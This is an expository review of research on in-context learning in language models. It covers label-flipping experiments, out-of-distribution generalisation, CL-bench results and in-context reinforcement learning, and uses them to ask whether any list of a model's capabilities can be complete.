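To carry out the 10,000-step procedure itself, a model has to get every step right. If it writes a twenty-line loop instead, it only has to get those lines right, because an interpreter then performs the steps almost without error. If each line is correct 99.9% of the time, the program is correct about 98% of the time. The model can often also test the program on a small case and fix it before running the whole thing.

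The interpreter also handles jobs that transformers are poorly suited to, such as exact arithmetic on long numbers or applying the same rule to every row of a large table. GPT-3's failure to reverse the letters of words would hardly matter if it had an interpreter, because one short line of Python can reverse a word. The model would only have to write that line when a task requires it.

A buyer who reads that a model can't reliably multiply 30-digit numbers would therefore be badly misled if the product includes an interpreter, as would one who reads that it can and then switches the interpreter off. An interpreter makes it much easier to carry out a known procedure exactly, but the model still has to understand the request, choose a method and supply the facts the method needs. An interpreter without access to outside data therefore won't reveal who wrote the unsigned letters.

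## Is in-context learning limited to what pretraining supplied?

If a language model sees three French sentences with their English translations in a prompt and then translates a fourth well, it must have learned the vocabulary and grammar in pretraining, because three examples are too few to teach them. The examples can only have indicated that the task was translation. One reply to the argument that no list of capabilities can be complete is that nearly all in-context learning works this way. On this view, users can describe endless tasks, but a model does well only on those that match something it learned in training. Its abilities would then be fixed at release, and a developer could in principle list them.

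### Examples as pointers to known tasks

This view dates from the first year of GPT-3. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argued that the main function of examples is "task location", which means finding the right task among those the model has already learned. They tried several prompts for translating French into English on a version of GPT-3 that probably had 13 billion weights. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100:

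| Prompt | Examples | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format | 0 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format | 10 | 27.9 |
| Only "French:" and "English:" | 0 | 33.3 |
| Only "French:" and "English:" | 1 | 27.6 |
| Only "French:" and "English:" | 10 | 33.4 |

With the simpler prompt, ten examples made almost no difference to the score. A single example lowered it, because GPT-3 sometimes treated the example and the new sentence as parts of one story. But translation is a favourable case for the task-location view. OpenAI had also reported a score of 38.3 with 64 examples, higher than any score in the table.

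Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested the idea much more widely. They gave six models, from GPT-2 Large with 774 million weights to GPT-3 with 175 billion, classification and multiple-choice questions from 26 datasets. Each prompt normally contained 16 examples. In one condition, the researchers replaced the correct answers in the examples with random ones, so a positive film review might be labelled "negative". For nearly all the models, scores fell by between 0 and 5 percentage points.

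Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered some models' scores by 3 to 16 points. When a model had to produce the label itself, using random English words as labels lowered its score by 5 to 16 points. The models seem to have used the examples mainly to find out what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and how to format them. Using more than eight examples hardly helped, which also makes sense if the examples only have to identify a task.

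Min and colleagues conclude that the models did not learn new tasks in the strict sense of picking up the link between inputs and labels from the prompt. They accept that adapting to the format and the possible answers is learning in a broader sense. Even the strict conclusion had exceptions, since random labels lowered one model's performance by almost 14 points on a dataset of financial news.

The experiment is also limited because most of its datasets tested abilities the models could well have had already, such as judging whether a review is positive. A person who can already tell a good review from a bad one can ignore wrong labels too, but might still learn an unfamiliar rule from correct ones. Also, when there are only two labels, random ones are right about half the time.

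*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) shows in theory that examples can locate a known task even when the instruction is unlike any in pretraining. The unfamiliar instruction lowers the odds of the right task by a fixed amount, while the evidence from the examples keeps growing. Suppose the instruction makes the right task 1,000 times less likely than its main rival, and each example is four times as likely under the right task as under the rival. Five examples bring the odds to about even, because 4⁵ is 1,024, and ten bring them to about 1,000 to 1 in favor of the right task. This part of the theory assumes that pretraining covered the task.

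### Labels that contradict training

Unlike random labels, flipped labels contain a rule that a model can learn, because every positive review is marked "negative" and every negative one "positive". Wei and colleagues (2023) used flipped labels in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* to test whether a model follows its prompt when the prompt contradicts its training. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that ignored the examples would keep its high score, and one that followed them would fall below 50%.

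The accuracy of text-davinci-002, averaged over several tasks, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. If it had reversed every answer, it would have scored 9.7%, so it followed the reversed labels in the examples most of the time. Small models barely changed their answers, but size was not the only thing that mattered. The original GPT-3 models dropped only to about chance level, even at 175 billion weights. PaLM fell as low as 31%, but Flan-PaLM, a version Google fine-tuned on tasks phrased as instructions, never fell clearly below chance.

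The researchers also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which give no hint of the task. Large models lost little accuracy. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 scored over 80%, while its predecessors scored near chance. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that larger models are better at learning new pairings of inputs and labels.

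Results for smaller open models are mixed. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) found that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with normal ones. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Kumar, 2025) tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights on eight tasks, and none ever gave a correct answer under the flipped meanings. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested, including two with only about 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights, could learn flipped labels on tasks such as recognising hate speech. So small models can sometimes learn flipped labels, and whether they do must depend partly on the tasks and prompts.

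*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on prompts where a nearby example suggests one answer and a rule spread across the prompt suggests another. About a third of the models favored copying the example. Most of the others favored the answer that followed the rule, and these models tended to be more accurate.

A model can follow flipped labels by judging the review as it learned to in training and then giving the opposite label, which does not require a wholly new ability. The results refute the claim that examples can only select a complete task learned in pretraining, but they are compatible with the weaker claim that pretraining has to supply the task's parts.

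### Functions outside the training family

Testing the weaker claim requires knowing exactly what a network trained on, which is easiest with toy models. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on numerical prompts, each showing points on either a straight line or a wave. The trained network identified which family the points came from and predicted further points well.

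The researchers then gave the network points from the sum of a line and a wave. If one dominated, the network did reasonably well by treating the function as a pure line or a pure wave. When both contributed substantially, its predictions were erratic, although it had trained on both lines and waves. It handled fairly unusual wave frequencies but failed on extreme ones, which made up only about 100 of its billion training examples. Yadlowsky and colleagues leave open how far this applies to language, where it's less clear what a family of tasks would be.

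Raventós and colleagues found that a network trained on a sufficiently varied set of tasks can solve tasks it wasn't trained on, but their new tasks came from the same family of linear functions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, trained networks on up to a million linear tasks and tested them on quadratic ones. Training on more linear tasks did not help. The networks did about as well as the best straight-line fit to the examples, much like the attention head that fitted a line to the squares 1, 4 and 9.

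When a network had trained on three families, it performed on new functions about as well as a network trained only on whichever family suited them best. Wang and colleagues explain this with a theorem about networks that train on a mixture of linear tasks. For any two training tasks α and β, the examples in the prompt change the weight that an ideal predictor gives to each:

> new weight of α / new weight of β = (old weight of α / old weight of β) × exp(Ψ₁ + Ψ₂)

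Ψ₁ shifts weight toward the task whose training inputs look more like those in the prompt, and Ψ₂ shifts it toward the task that makes smaller errors on the examples. If the two tasks start with equal weight, Ψ₁ is 0 and Ψ₂ is 3, then α ends up with about 20 times the weight of β, or 95% of their combined weight. These weights are relative, so the predictor can put nearly all its weight on a task that fits the examples badly if every other task it has learned fits them worse.

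The same study tested two of Meta's language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. In one task, the models had to sort tokens into ten classes by a random rule based on 30 of the 4,096 numbers that represent each token inside Llama-3-8B. That model's accuracy stayed near the 10% expected from guessing, even with hundreds of examples, and Llama-2-7B failed in the same way. Both did much better when they only had to find an earlier copy of the token and repeat its label. A small transformer trained on similar sorting tasks learned to do them in context, though with far fewer numbers per token, so the task is not impossible in principle.

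In another test, Llama-3-8B had to give an answer with its letters reversed. Asked for the capital of Peru, for example, it should write "amiL". It was more likely to reverse the country's name and write "ureP". The researchers attribute this to spelling a given word backwards being the more common task, though both are rare.

These failures are real, but the sorting rule is an odd one to generalise from. The prompt is a long list of unrelated tokens, divided into groups for no apparent reason, and people seldom ask a chatbot to find such a rule. Both models are also small and date from 2023 and 2024, and the study doesn't show whether a much larger one would do better.

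A deeper problem is that this conclusion is hard to test on language models. Kossen and colleagues found that models could use examples in the prompt to identify who wrote private messages by their style, even though the messages weren't in the pretraining data. This suggests that the archive's 500 unsigned letters might be attributable if it also has signed letters by the same people. Wang and colleagues answer that pretraining may have included other authorship puzzles. That may well be true, but if we take every success as evidence that training contained something similar, and every failure as evidence that it didn't, no experiment on such a model can count against the theory. To test it, researchers need a measure of similarity they can apply before seeing the result.

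### Unfamiliar symbols and hidden grids

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, tried to reduce the help that pretraining could give by using artificial data, such as strings of arbitrary symbols. He tested four models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE. Each made 1.89 million predictions across nine tasks. For example, a model had to decide whether a string contained "abcabb", whether one string was the reverse of another, or whether a series of moves led through a maze. Because he deliberately mislabelled 5% of the cases, a model that had learned a task perfectly would score 95%.

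Accuracy usually peaked with 50 to 100 examples, whereas Min and colleagues saw little improvement after eight. Needing so many examples looks more like learning a rule than recognising a task, though recognition may also take more examples when the symbols are strange. With enough examples, the models did nearly as well when random words replaced the instructions as they did with ordinary prompts, so they must have been getting most of their information from the examples.

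The models often learned the tasks unreliably. With the best prompt for each task, they averaged 94% accuracy on finding the substring "abcabb" but only 63% on the maze and 61% on reversed strings, where guessing would give about 50%. The substring and maze tasks belong to the same formal class, since a machine with a fixed number of states can solve either, so that classification did not predict the 31-point difference. On reversed strings, a simple method that looks up the most similar known cases scored 72%, although it had 2,000 examples.

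Accuracy also fell when the test cases came from a different distribution than the examples. The decline was more than three times as steep with a chain of thought as with examples alone. In learning theory, a learner has mastered a task only if its error stays low whatever distribution the cases come from. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning counts mathematically as learning but isn't a robust form of it. He left out reasoning models, which he expects to do better on these tasks but still to be brittle and inconsistent.

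*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, by Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), tests some reasoning models. The researchers arrange 16 unrelated words at random in a four-by-four grid that the model never sees. The prompt lists the words in the order someone would meet them while wandering at random from square to square. It then gives a few examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two rows below, and asks the model to apply the rule to another word. Pretraining can't have supplied the answer, because it depends on the random arrangement.

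The first tests used four open models: OLMo 2 13B and three versions of Gemma 3. As a model read the list, its internal vectors came to reflect the grid, with neighbouring words closer together. But accuracy on the rule reached only about 40% on the small grid and was lower on a five-by-five one. When the prompt gave the coordinates of every word, some of the models scored over 75%. The models had information about the layout and could often apply the rule, but they struggled to use the two together.

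The researchers then tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all among the strongest models of 2025. Some did fairly well when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models were almost perfect once the prompt stated the layout, so the rule itself was not what made the task hard. The models still made mistakes when told that the layout was a grid and that the rule moved words between positions.

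Newer models could handle lines, which reduced the problem but did not remove it. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, and the 2025 scores are a poor guide to what those can do. When a model fails, the comparison with stated coordinates should remain useful for telling whether it lacks a skill or has the skills but fails to connect them.

### Emergent abilities as in-context learning

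In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) draw the most reassuring conclusion from this line of thought. An emergent ability is one that large models have and small ones lack, and that nobody could have predicted from the small ones. Such abilities worry safety researchers because larger models might gain dangerous ones. Lu and colleagues tested how many remain when a model gets no examples and has not been fine-tuned to follow instructions.

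The researchers tested 20 models on 22 tasks. Under these conditions, the largest GPT-3 model improved clearly and unpredictably over chance on only two tasks. One involved the grammar of nonsense words and the other involved recalling facts about Hinduism, and neither requires reasoning. Two more tasks showed gains of less than 5 percentage points, which the researchers treat as marginal. However, one of these was StrategyQA, and by their own count only 27 of 50 sample questions from it could be answered from memory. They conclude that the supposed emergent abilities come from in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language.

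Instruction-tuned models do well even without examples. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because instruction tuning teaches a model to turn an instruction into something it can handle by the same mechanism it uses for examples. To test this, they compared GPT-J, which was given examples but was not instruction-tuned, with Flan-T5-large, which was instruction-tuned but given no examples. The two models' performance differed markedly on only five of 21 tasks. This overlap fits the theory, but two models may also succeed on the same tasks because those tasks are easier.

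The largest models in the study had 175 billion weights, and all the models date from 2023 or earlier. The researchers extend their conclusion to any model that hallucinates or needs careful prompting, including GPT-4, which they did not test. They chose GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, partly because even the latest models at the time struggled with it. Current models solve such problems routinely, so any conclusion about which abilities they lack would need new tests.

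Even if the theory is correct, it doesn't make a model's abilities much easier to list. Anyone using a general model can also use its in-context learning, so if a prompt gets the model to perform a task reliably, that task is a prompt-reachable capability, whatever the mechanism. Lu and colleagues point out that in-context learning is itself predictable, since smaller models have it to a lesser degree. But we can know that a larger model will be better at learning from prompts without knowing what people will be able to get it to do.

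### Could anyone write the limit down?

If pretraining does limit what any prompt can draw out of a model, a developer who bases a specification on that limit has to say what pretraining supplied. This is easy for the toy network trained on lines and waves. The developer can state that the network fits either kind of function, give the range of frequencies it was trained on, and warn that it may fail on mixtures of lines and waves.

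Outsiders often can't see a general model's training data. Lu and colleagues had to assume that no test questions had leaked into it beyond the cases developers reported. Publishing the data would help, but even for OLMo 2, whose developers have released its training data, someone would still have to work out which abilities the model learned from trillions of tokens of text.

A theorem in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) shows what a precise limit might look like. In simplified form:

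> average error on new tasks ≤ average error on pretraining tasks + C × distance between the two collections of tasks

The distance measures how much one collection of tasks would have to change to become the other, and C is a constant. If the new tasks are close to the old ones, the model is guaranteed to do nearly as well on them. To use this guarantee, a developer needs to describe the pretraining tasks and measure how far away the new ones are, and nobody knows how to do either for a large collection of text. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the error, so a large distance removes the guarantee but doesn't show that the model will fail or that it lacks a capability.

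Developers would face a second difficulty even with a complete inventory of what pretraining supplied, because a prompt can combine familiar skills into an unfamiliar task. In Tong and colleagues' theoretical interpretation, a model can still do a long task that never occurred in pretraining if the task can be divided into subtasks that did. For example, the archivist might ask the model to translate a letter, date it from its contents and file it under her code, a job that probably appears nowhere in the training data. The skills can also work on material that is new to the model, as in *CL-bench* (2026), where the model has to reason with knowledge supplied in the prompt.

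Reynolds and McDonell, who introduced the task-location view, did not think it made a model's abilities easy to list. They wrote that natural language gives us "an inexhaustible number of functions" that we know well but have no names for. So even if a prompt only selects among existing abilities, the model can perform tasks that no one would have thought to put in a specification.

A defender of the reply could propose a specification that lists the skills and adds that the model can combine them. That addition would be short and general, like the rules in a calculator's manual, but the evidence suggests it would often be false. The toy network could fit lines and waves but not their sum. GPT-4o reversed and capitalised the words of a sentence but did not replace "dog" with "cat". The Gemini models could apply the rule on a stated grid and usually tell that a list of words came from a grid,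 but they failed when they had to do both.

A list of a model's skills therefore doesn't reliably set an upper or lower limit on what the model can do. The model may combine skills to do things that no single skill would suggest, and it may fail at a task even when it has every skill the task requires. Even if a suitable plan exists, someone has to find it, so a test of whether the model can manage alone has to leave the plan out of the prompt.

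The reply works best for the narrow systems Drexler had in mind, provided a company trains them for one job on documented data. A company that adapts a general model to the same job would have to know what the original developer put into the training data and how the resulting skills combine.

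## How well do models use rules and facts that were absent from their training?

A grammar book might teach a model a language that was missing from its training. Kalamang, spoken by fewer than 200 people in Indonesian Papua, is a good test case because hardly any of it is on the web. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) gave language models passages from a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and several hundred sentences with English translations. It scored the models' translations from 0 to 100 by how closely the characters matched a reference translation. The best model scores were 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, compared with 51.6 and 57.0 for a person who had learned Kalamang from the same materials.

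The models of 2023 could take in only part of the book at once. In 2024, Google put the whole book into the context window of Gemini 1.5 Pro, along with a dictionary and about 400 translated sentences. Google reported that the model translated into Kalamang about as well as the person had.

*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) separated the book's translated examples from its explanations to test whether Gemini had learned the language from the grammatical explanations. Almost all of the improvement came from the examples. A conventional translation model fine-tuned on example sentences did about as well as a language model given the book. Grammatical information was more useful for tasks about grammar itself, such as judging whether a sentence is well formed.

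The models still learned Kalamang from the prompt, since their training had included almost none of it. But the specification "translates an unfamiliar language when given a grammar book" would mislead a linguist whose grammar has long explanations and few translated sentences.

### Examples in pictures

In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind gave the video generator Veo 3 a still image and a written instruction. Without further training, Veo 3 could do many jobs that engineers usually build separate systems for, such as finding the edges of objects.

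In one test, Veo 3 was given an image with an example of an object before and after a change, and had to change a second object in the same way. It usually succeeded when the colour changed, but did worse than random guessing on reflections and rotations. A person would probably find all of these examples about equally clear, so the difference is as hard to predict as GPT-3's trouble with reversing words. Google hasn't published Veo 3's training data, so it is hard to say how much of this was new to the model.

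### A benchmark of invented and altered knowledge

CL-bench covers a much wider range of new knowledge. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Tencent and Fudan University, released it in February. It has 1,899 tasks based on 500 contexts, each a body of reading material that goes into the prompt. Inputs average about 10,400 tokens, and the longest is 65,000. Experts spent around 20 hours on each context and its tasks.

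The experts made up some of the knowledge, such as the legal system of a fictional country or a programming language with its own syntax. They also altered real material, for instance by changing historical events or scientific definitions. Other contexts use obscure or very recent documents, including manuals for newly released products. (Those documents may well be in the training data of later models, so this part of the benchmark will age.)

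To check that the tasks depended on the contexts, the researchers gave GPT-5.1 a random sample of 1,000 tasks with the contexts removed. It solved 0.9% of them. With the contexts, it solved 23.7% of the full benchmark, the best score among ten leading models, which averaged 17.2%.

| What the model has to do | Tasks | GPT-5.1 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason with specialist knowledge | 663 | 25.3% | 17.9% |
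| Apply a system of rules | 566 | 23.7% | 17.3% |
| Carry out a procedure | 471 | 23.8% | 18.5% |
| Find laws in data, or work within a simulation | 199 | 18.1% | 11.8% |

Dou and colleagues conclude from the last row that models find it harder to work out a law from data than to apply one stated in the context. That may be true, but the category combines different kinds of task. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks with experimental data, above its overall score, but only 16.8% of those with observational data. Most models scored below 11% on the simulations. These contexts are also the longest, and every model did worse as contexts grew. Most solved roughly 25–35% of tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens and 5–10% of those with contexts over 32,000. Length could therefore explain part of the low average.

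Some errors seem specific to finding patterns. *LEAPS* (2026), which tests how well models find patterns in long texts, reports that they can settle on spurious ones and draw wrong conclusions from them.

There are large differences within the other rows too. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks about legal and regulatory provisions, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%, but most models scored below 15% on invented mathematics, which belongs to the same category. A buyer could not have relied on the version number either, since GPT-5.2 scored 18.1%, well below its predecessor.

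### One missed criterion fails the task

CL-bench's scoring is unusually strict. Each task has a list of yes-or-no criteria, 16.6 on average, and an answer has to meet all of them to count as a solution. Suppose a model meets each criterion 92% of the time and its errors are independent. Its chance of solving an average task is

> 0.92^16.6 ≈ 0.25

A score of about 25% could therefore come from a model that gets nearly everything right.

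Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, ran GPT-5.1 at medium reasoning effort. It met 76.01% of the criteria and solved 22.55% of the tasks. If its errors had been independent, it would have met every criterion on only about 1% of tasks with an average number of criteria. Part of the difference arises because the number of criteria varies. The chance of meeting all of them would be 25% for a task with five criteria and close to zero for the task with the most, which has 114. The errors probably also cluster, so that the model gets everything right on some tasks and misses several criteria on others.

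Zhong and colleagues' figures don't really support their description of most of the failures as near-misses. Only 281 tasks, about a fifth of the failures, failed by a single criterion, and the average failed answer missed about five. If one missed criterion per task were allowed, GPT-5.1's score would rise to about 37%.

Whether a partly correct answer is useful depends on the task. In one CL-bench task, the user wants a drone to deliver hazardous material in gusting wind and tells the model to call a function that skips the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro noticed that the invented manual contains no such function and refused to use it. But its proposed alternative left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance and did not fill in the drone's number or destination. The answer met two of the four criteria and received no credit, which seems fair for a flight plan. A few omissions might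 have been acceptable if the user had wanted a summary of the manual.

GPT-5.1 may have had some relevant knowledge even though it solved only 0.9% of tasks without the contexts. Under strict scoring, a model that already knew enough to meet 70% of the criteria would still solve only about 0.3% of tasks with an average number of criteria, if its errors were independent. The low score does show that the contexts supplied something essential.

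Comparing the share of criteria met with and without the context would be more informative. *Learning to Learn from Context* (AllSpark Team, 2026) uses this method to select training questions. It keeps a question only if a model meets at least 60% of the criteria with the document, at most 30% without it, and the gap is at least 40 points. The paper also describes a model that answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly from memory. After the team changed names and numbers in the standard, the model scored almost zero when it was not given the altered version. This is good evidence that small changes to a familiar document can prevent a model from answering questions about it from memory.

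GPT-5.1 judges the answers, and annotators found it over 90% accurate on a sample of 100. But an answer must meet every criterion to pass, so a judge that wrongly rejected 1% of the criteria an answer had met would fail about 15% of perfect answers. Dou and colleagues also didn't measure how well people do, so nobody knows how far 23.7% is from a good human score.

### Rules that the request does not mention

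Zhong and colleagues tried twelve existing methods on GPT-5.1, including several for retrieving or reorganising passages and others for checking the answer. None raised the score by more than one percentage point, which suggests that models don't fail mainly because they can't find the relevant passage in a long context.

They then sorted the criteria by what each one tests. A criterion tests content if it depends on which facts the answer states, and a local rule if it depends on whether the answer follows the context's own requirements for form, procedure, checks or actions. In their example, a 40,000-token document describes a stream of events, and the user asks for a log of any anomalies. If a reserved event number is missing, the log must contain the exact label "Sequence_Gap_Warning". A model that reports the missing number in its own words fails this criterion, even though it has understood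 the data.

Local rules made up 55.4% of the criteria and content 22.6%, and the rest were ambiguous. Of the tasks that failed by one criterion, 75.3% missed a local rule. Only 23.3% of these rules could be inferred from the user's request, but 95.5% could be traced to the context or the task, so few were arbitrary.

When the researchers asked the model to list the requirements before answering, its lists covered 94.4% of the local rules that the benchmark tests. They built a scaffold in which the model lists the requirements, writes a draft, checks the draft against the list and repairs it. With this scaffold, GPT-5.1's score rose from 22.55% to 28.14%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.14% to 22.31%. When the researchers shuffled the lists between tasks, the score fell below its starting point, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement.

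This is an elicitation gap, the difference between a model's performance on a test and the best it could have given. An evaluator who used only the direct prompt would have underestimated both models.

Even when the scaffold put GPT-5.1's own list of requirements in the prompt, the model met no type of local rule more than about 85% of the time. It often identified what the context required and then didn't do it. Dou and colleagues found similar problems when they analyzed the original answers. Among GPT-5.1's failures, 55.3% ignored something in the context, 61.5% misapplied something in it, and many did both.

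Knowledge from training can also interfere with a model's use of new information. *Context-CoT* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had a dishwasher manual in its prompt but relied on assumptions the manual didn't support. The same error would be harmful in an archive whose filing code looked almost like a standard one.

### Scores since February 2026

The highest published CL-bench score is 28.14%, which Zhong and colleagues reached in July 2026 using GPT-5.1 with their scaffold. *Ask Before You Answer* (2026) still cited it as the best reported result in October. The best score for a newer model without a scaffold is 27.6%, which *Learning to Learn from Context* reported for Hy4-preview on September 27. Neither comparison includes the strongest American models of autumn 2026, which may do considerably better.

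The AllSpark Team also showed that training can improve this ability. It rewrote 3,515 public documents, generated about 10,000 questions about them, and fine-tuned a model with 35 billion weights on another model's reasoning and answers. The fine-tuned model's CL-bench score rose from 13.7% to 22.8%. Further training with rewards for meeting the criteria raised it to 24.6%, slightly above the 23.9% scored by Qwen3.8-2.4T, which has over a trillion weights. The trained model did slightly worse on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, so it seems to have become better at using documents without learning more about the world.

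Some of the gain may come from familiarity with this kind of test, because the team chose its documents to match 16 of CL-bench's 18 subject areas. Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* describes a companion benchmark built from everyday messages, scattered notes and records of activity. The model improved less on that benchmark, from 8.4% to 13.8%, and Hy4-preview had the top score in the comparison with 21.5%.

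Models also struggle with contexts that include pictures. *CLBench-V* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 3,443 questions about material such as subway maps, scientific figures and financial reports. The best overall score was 0.2847 out of 1. One model was best at finding evidence in the material and at learning new rules from it, but another was best at applying new facts. "Learns from documents" is therefore too broad to be a single line in a specification.

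GPT-5.1 solved almost none of the tasks in CL-bench until the prompt provided the missing rules and facts, so a specification based only on its pretraining would have left out nearly everything it could do on the benchmark. Even with those rules and facts, it failed three tasks in four, so a developer would have been wrong to promise that it could do every task its prompt fully explained.

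## Can a model learn from rewards and its own notes within one context?

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives rewards, numbers that score how well it did. Over many attempts it changes its behaviour to get more reward, normally by updating its weights. In-context reinforcement learning keeps the weights fixed and puts the record of attempts and rewards into the context. The model has to improve by reading that record, much as an attention head can carry out a step of gradient descent on the examples in a prompt. A model that can do this might become good at a task after release without anyone explaining the task to it, which would make its abilities even harder to list.

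### Networks trained to improve

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained transformers to learn from rewards within one context. They first ran an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on many small tasks and saved its whole learning history for each one, from early mistakes to skilled play. Then they trained a transformer to predict the next action in these histories. Because the algorithm got better over each history, the transformer could predict well only if it learned how the algorithm improves.

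In one task, an agent moves around a dark nine-by-nine grid and has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, with a reward of 1 for each. The key and the door can each be in any of the 81 squares, so there are 81², or 6,561, versions of the task. The training histories covered fewer than 2,000 of them. In each test, the trained transformer started with an empty context and improved by trial and error, with no change to its weights. Its play became nearly optimal, mostly on versions that weren't in the training histories.

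This worked only because the histories showed learning. A transformer trained on expert play alone mostly failed to explore or improve. The context also had to be long enough for two to four complete attempts, since a shorter one shows little progress between attempts.

A developer could specify such a network fairly well by describing the grids, the rewards and the number of attempts it needs. But Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* that the method can require long contexts and that the transformer can inherit the original algorithm's poor choices. They got better results, especially from mediocre training data, by also training the network to estimate how much reward each action would lead to.

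### Showing a language model its scores

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, argue that ordinary language models can already do in-context reinforcement learning, without special training. Their loop works as follows:

1. The model receives a task and writes an answer.
2. A scorer gives the answer a number. The scorer can be a program, a simulated environment or the same model with a different prompt.
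3. The software adds the answer and its score, with the label "Reward", to a growing record.
4. The model receives the whole record, the task and an instruction. In one version, the instruction alternates between trying something completely different from every earlier answer and aiming for a higher reward.
5. The software repeats steps 2 to 4, for example for 50 rounds.

One of the tasks was the Game of 24, in which a player has to make 24 from four numbers, using each once. GPT-4.1 proposed the steps and scored each from 0 to 3 according to whether the remaining numbers could still make 24. In one attempt with 4, 9, 10 and 13, the first two steps were 9 + 10 = 19 and 19 − 13 = 6. Each step earned a 3, and together they left 4 and 6. The last step added these to make 10 and earned a 0. To reach 24, a model that reads this record only has to multiply 4 and 6 instead of adding them.

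After 50 rounds, the model had solved 90% of the puzzles, compared with 49% when it made independent attempts without a record. Both figures count a puzzle as solved if any attempt was right, so a user would still need a way to identify the correct attempt. On ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, GPT-4.1 mini's best scores averaged 88 out of 100 with the loop and 75 with independent attempts. The loop also raised the score of Qwen3-32B, an open model, on competition mathematics from 22.5% to 46.7%. A method in which the model criticises its own answers in words did nearly as well, at 43.3%.

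These gains alone don't show that the model learned from the rewards, because the record also contains the attempts. A model given the attempt above without any scores might also reach 24 by multiplying 4 by 6.

### What happens when the rewards are wrong

In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (October 2026), Kwon, Koh and colleagues separated the two by altering only the rewards. They ran a similar loop with Qwen-3.5-9B on ScienceWorld and on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, where the reward was the share of tests a program passed.

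| What the record contained | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing (independent attempts) | Baseline |
| Attempts with their true rewards | Clearly above the baseline on all three benchmarks |
| Attempts with random rewards | About the same as with true rewards |
| Attempts without rewards | About the same as with true rewards |
| Attempts with flipped rewards, so that the best looked worst | Slightly lower on the programming problems, but still well above the baseline |

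The improvement over independent attempts is real, but the rewards can't be its main cause, because the improvement remains when the rewards are wrong or missing. Comparing only the first two rows would not have shown this, since those prompts differ in both attempts and rewards. Similarly, Min and colleagues found that random labels in a prompt's examples often do little harm.

A small effect is still possible. On MBPP+, scores with true rewards were 2.8 percentage points higher than with random ones, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −4.2 to 9.8.

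Kwon and colleagues then tested six models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on the programming problems. Each model saw the same five attempts at a problem under every reward condition. Of the 360 pairs of model and problem, 213 showed no improvement over independent attempts. Another 133 improved but did at least as well with random or flipped rewards, and only 14 did best with true rewards. If rewards made no difference and scores never tied, true rewards would still come first in about a third of the 147 pairs that improved, not just 14. Many scores must therefore have tied, which makes this count a poor measure of how much the rewards matter.

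Qwen-3.5-9B seems to have read the rewards but mostly copied the attempts. Without a record in the prompt, 16.3% of its programs matched one of ten stored attempts by chance. This rose to 34.3% when the prompt showed those attempts without rewards, and was 30.5% with true rewards. Labelling every attempt a complete failure lowered the rate only to about 27%, and an instruction to try a different direction barely changed it. But moving the best attempt to the end of the record increased how often the model reproduced that attempt from 3.0% to 13.2%.

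Song and colleagues had run controls too, and found that performance dropped without rewards. But one of their controls also told the model to explore in every round, so it changed the instruction along with the rewards. Another control set every reward to 0, which could falsely signal to the model that every attempt had failed. Their best evidence comes from a different task, in which a model had to reconstruct the abstracts of papers published after its training. Its score kept rising for 200 rounds, while the scores of independent attempts soon levelled off. Copying is a less obvious explanation there, because the model had never seen the abstracts.

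Both groups may be right about their own tasks. Song and colleagues' Game of 24 scored each step, which helps to locate a mistake, while Kwon and colleagues' programs received one score each. The form of the reward also seems to matter. On ScienceWorld, Kwon and colleagues found that flipped rewards did more harm when they were words such as "failure" and "partial success" than when they were numbers. They tested no models with more than 100 billion weights, so larger ones may make better use of rewards.

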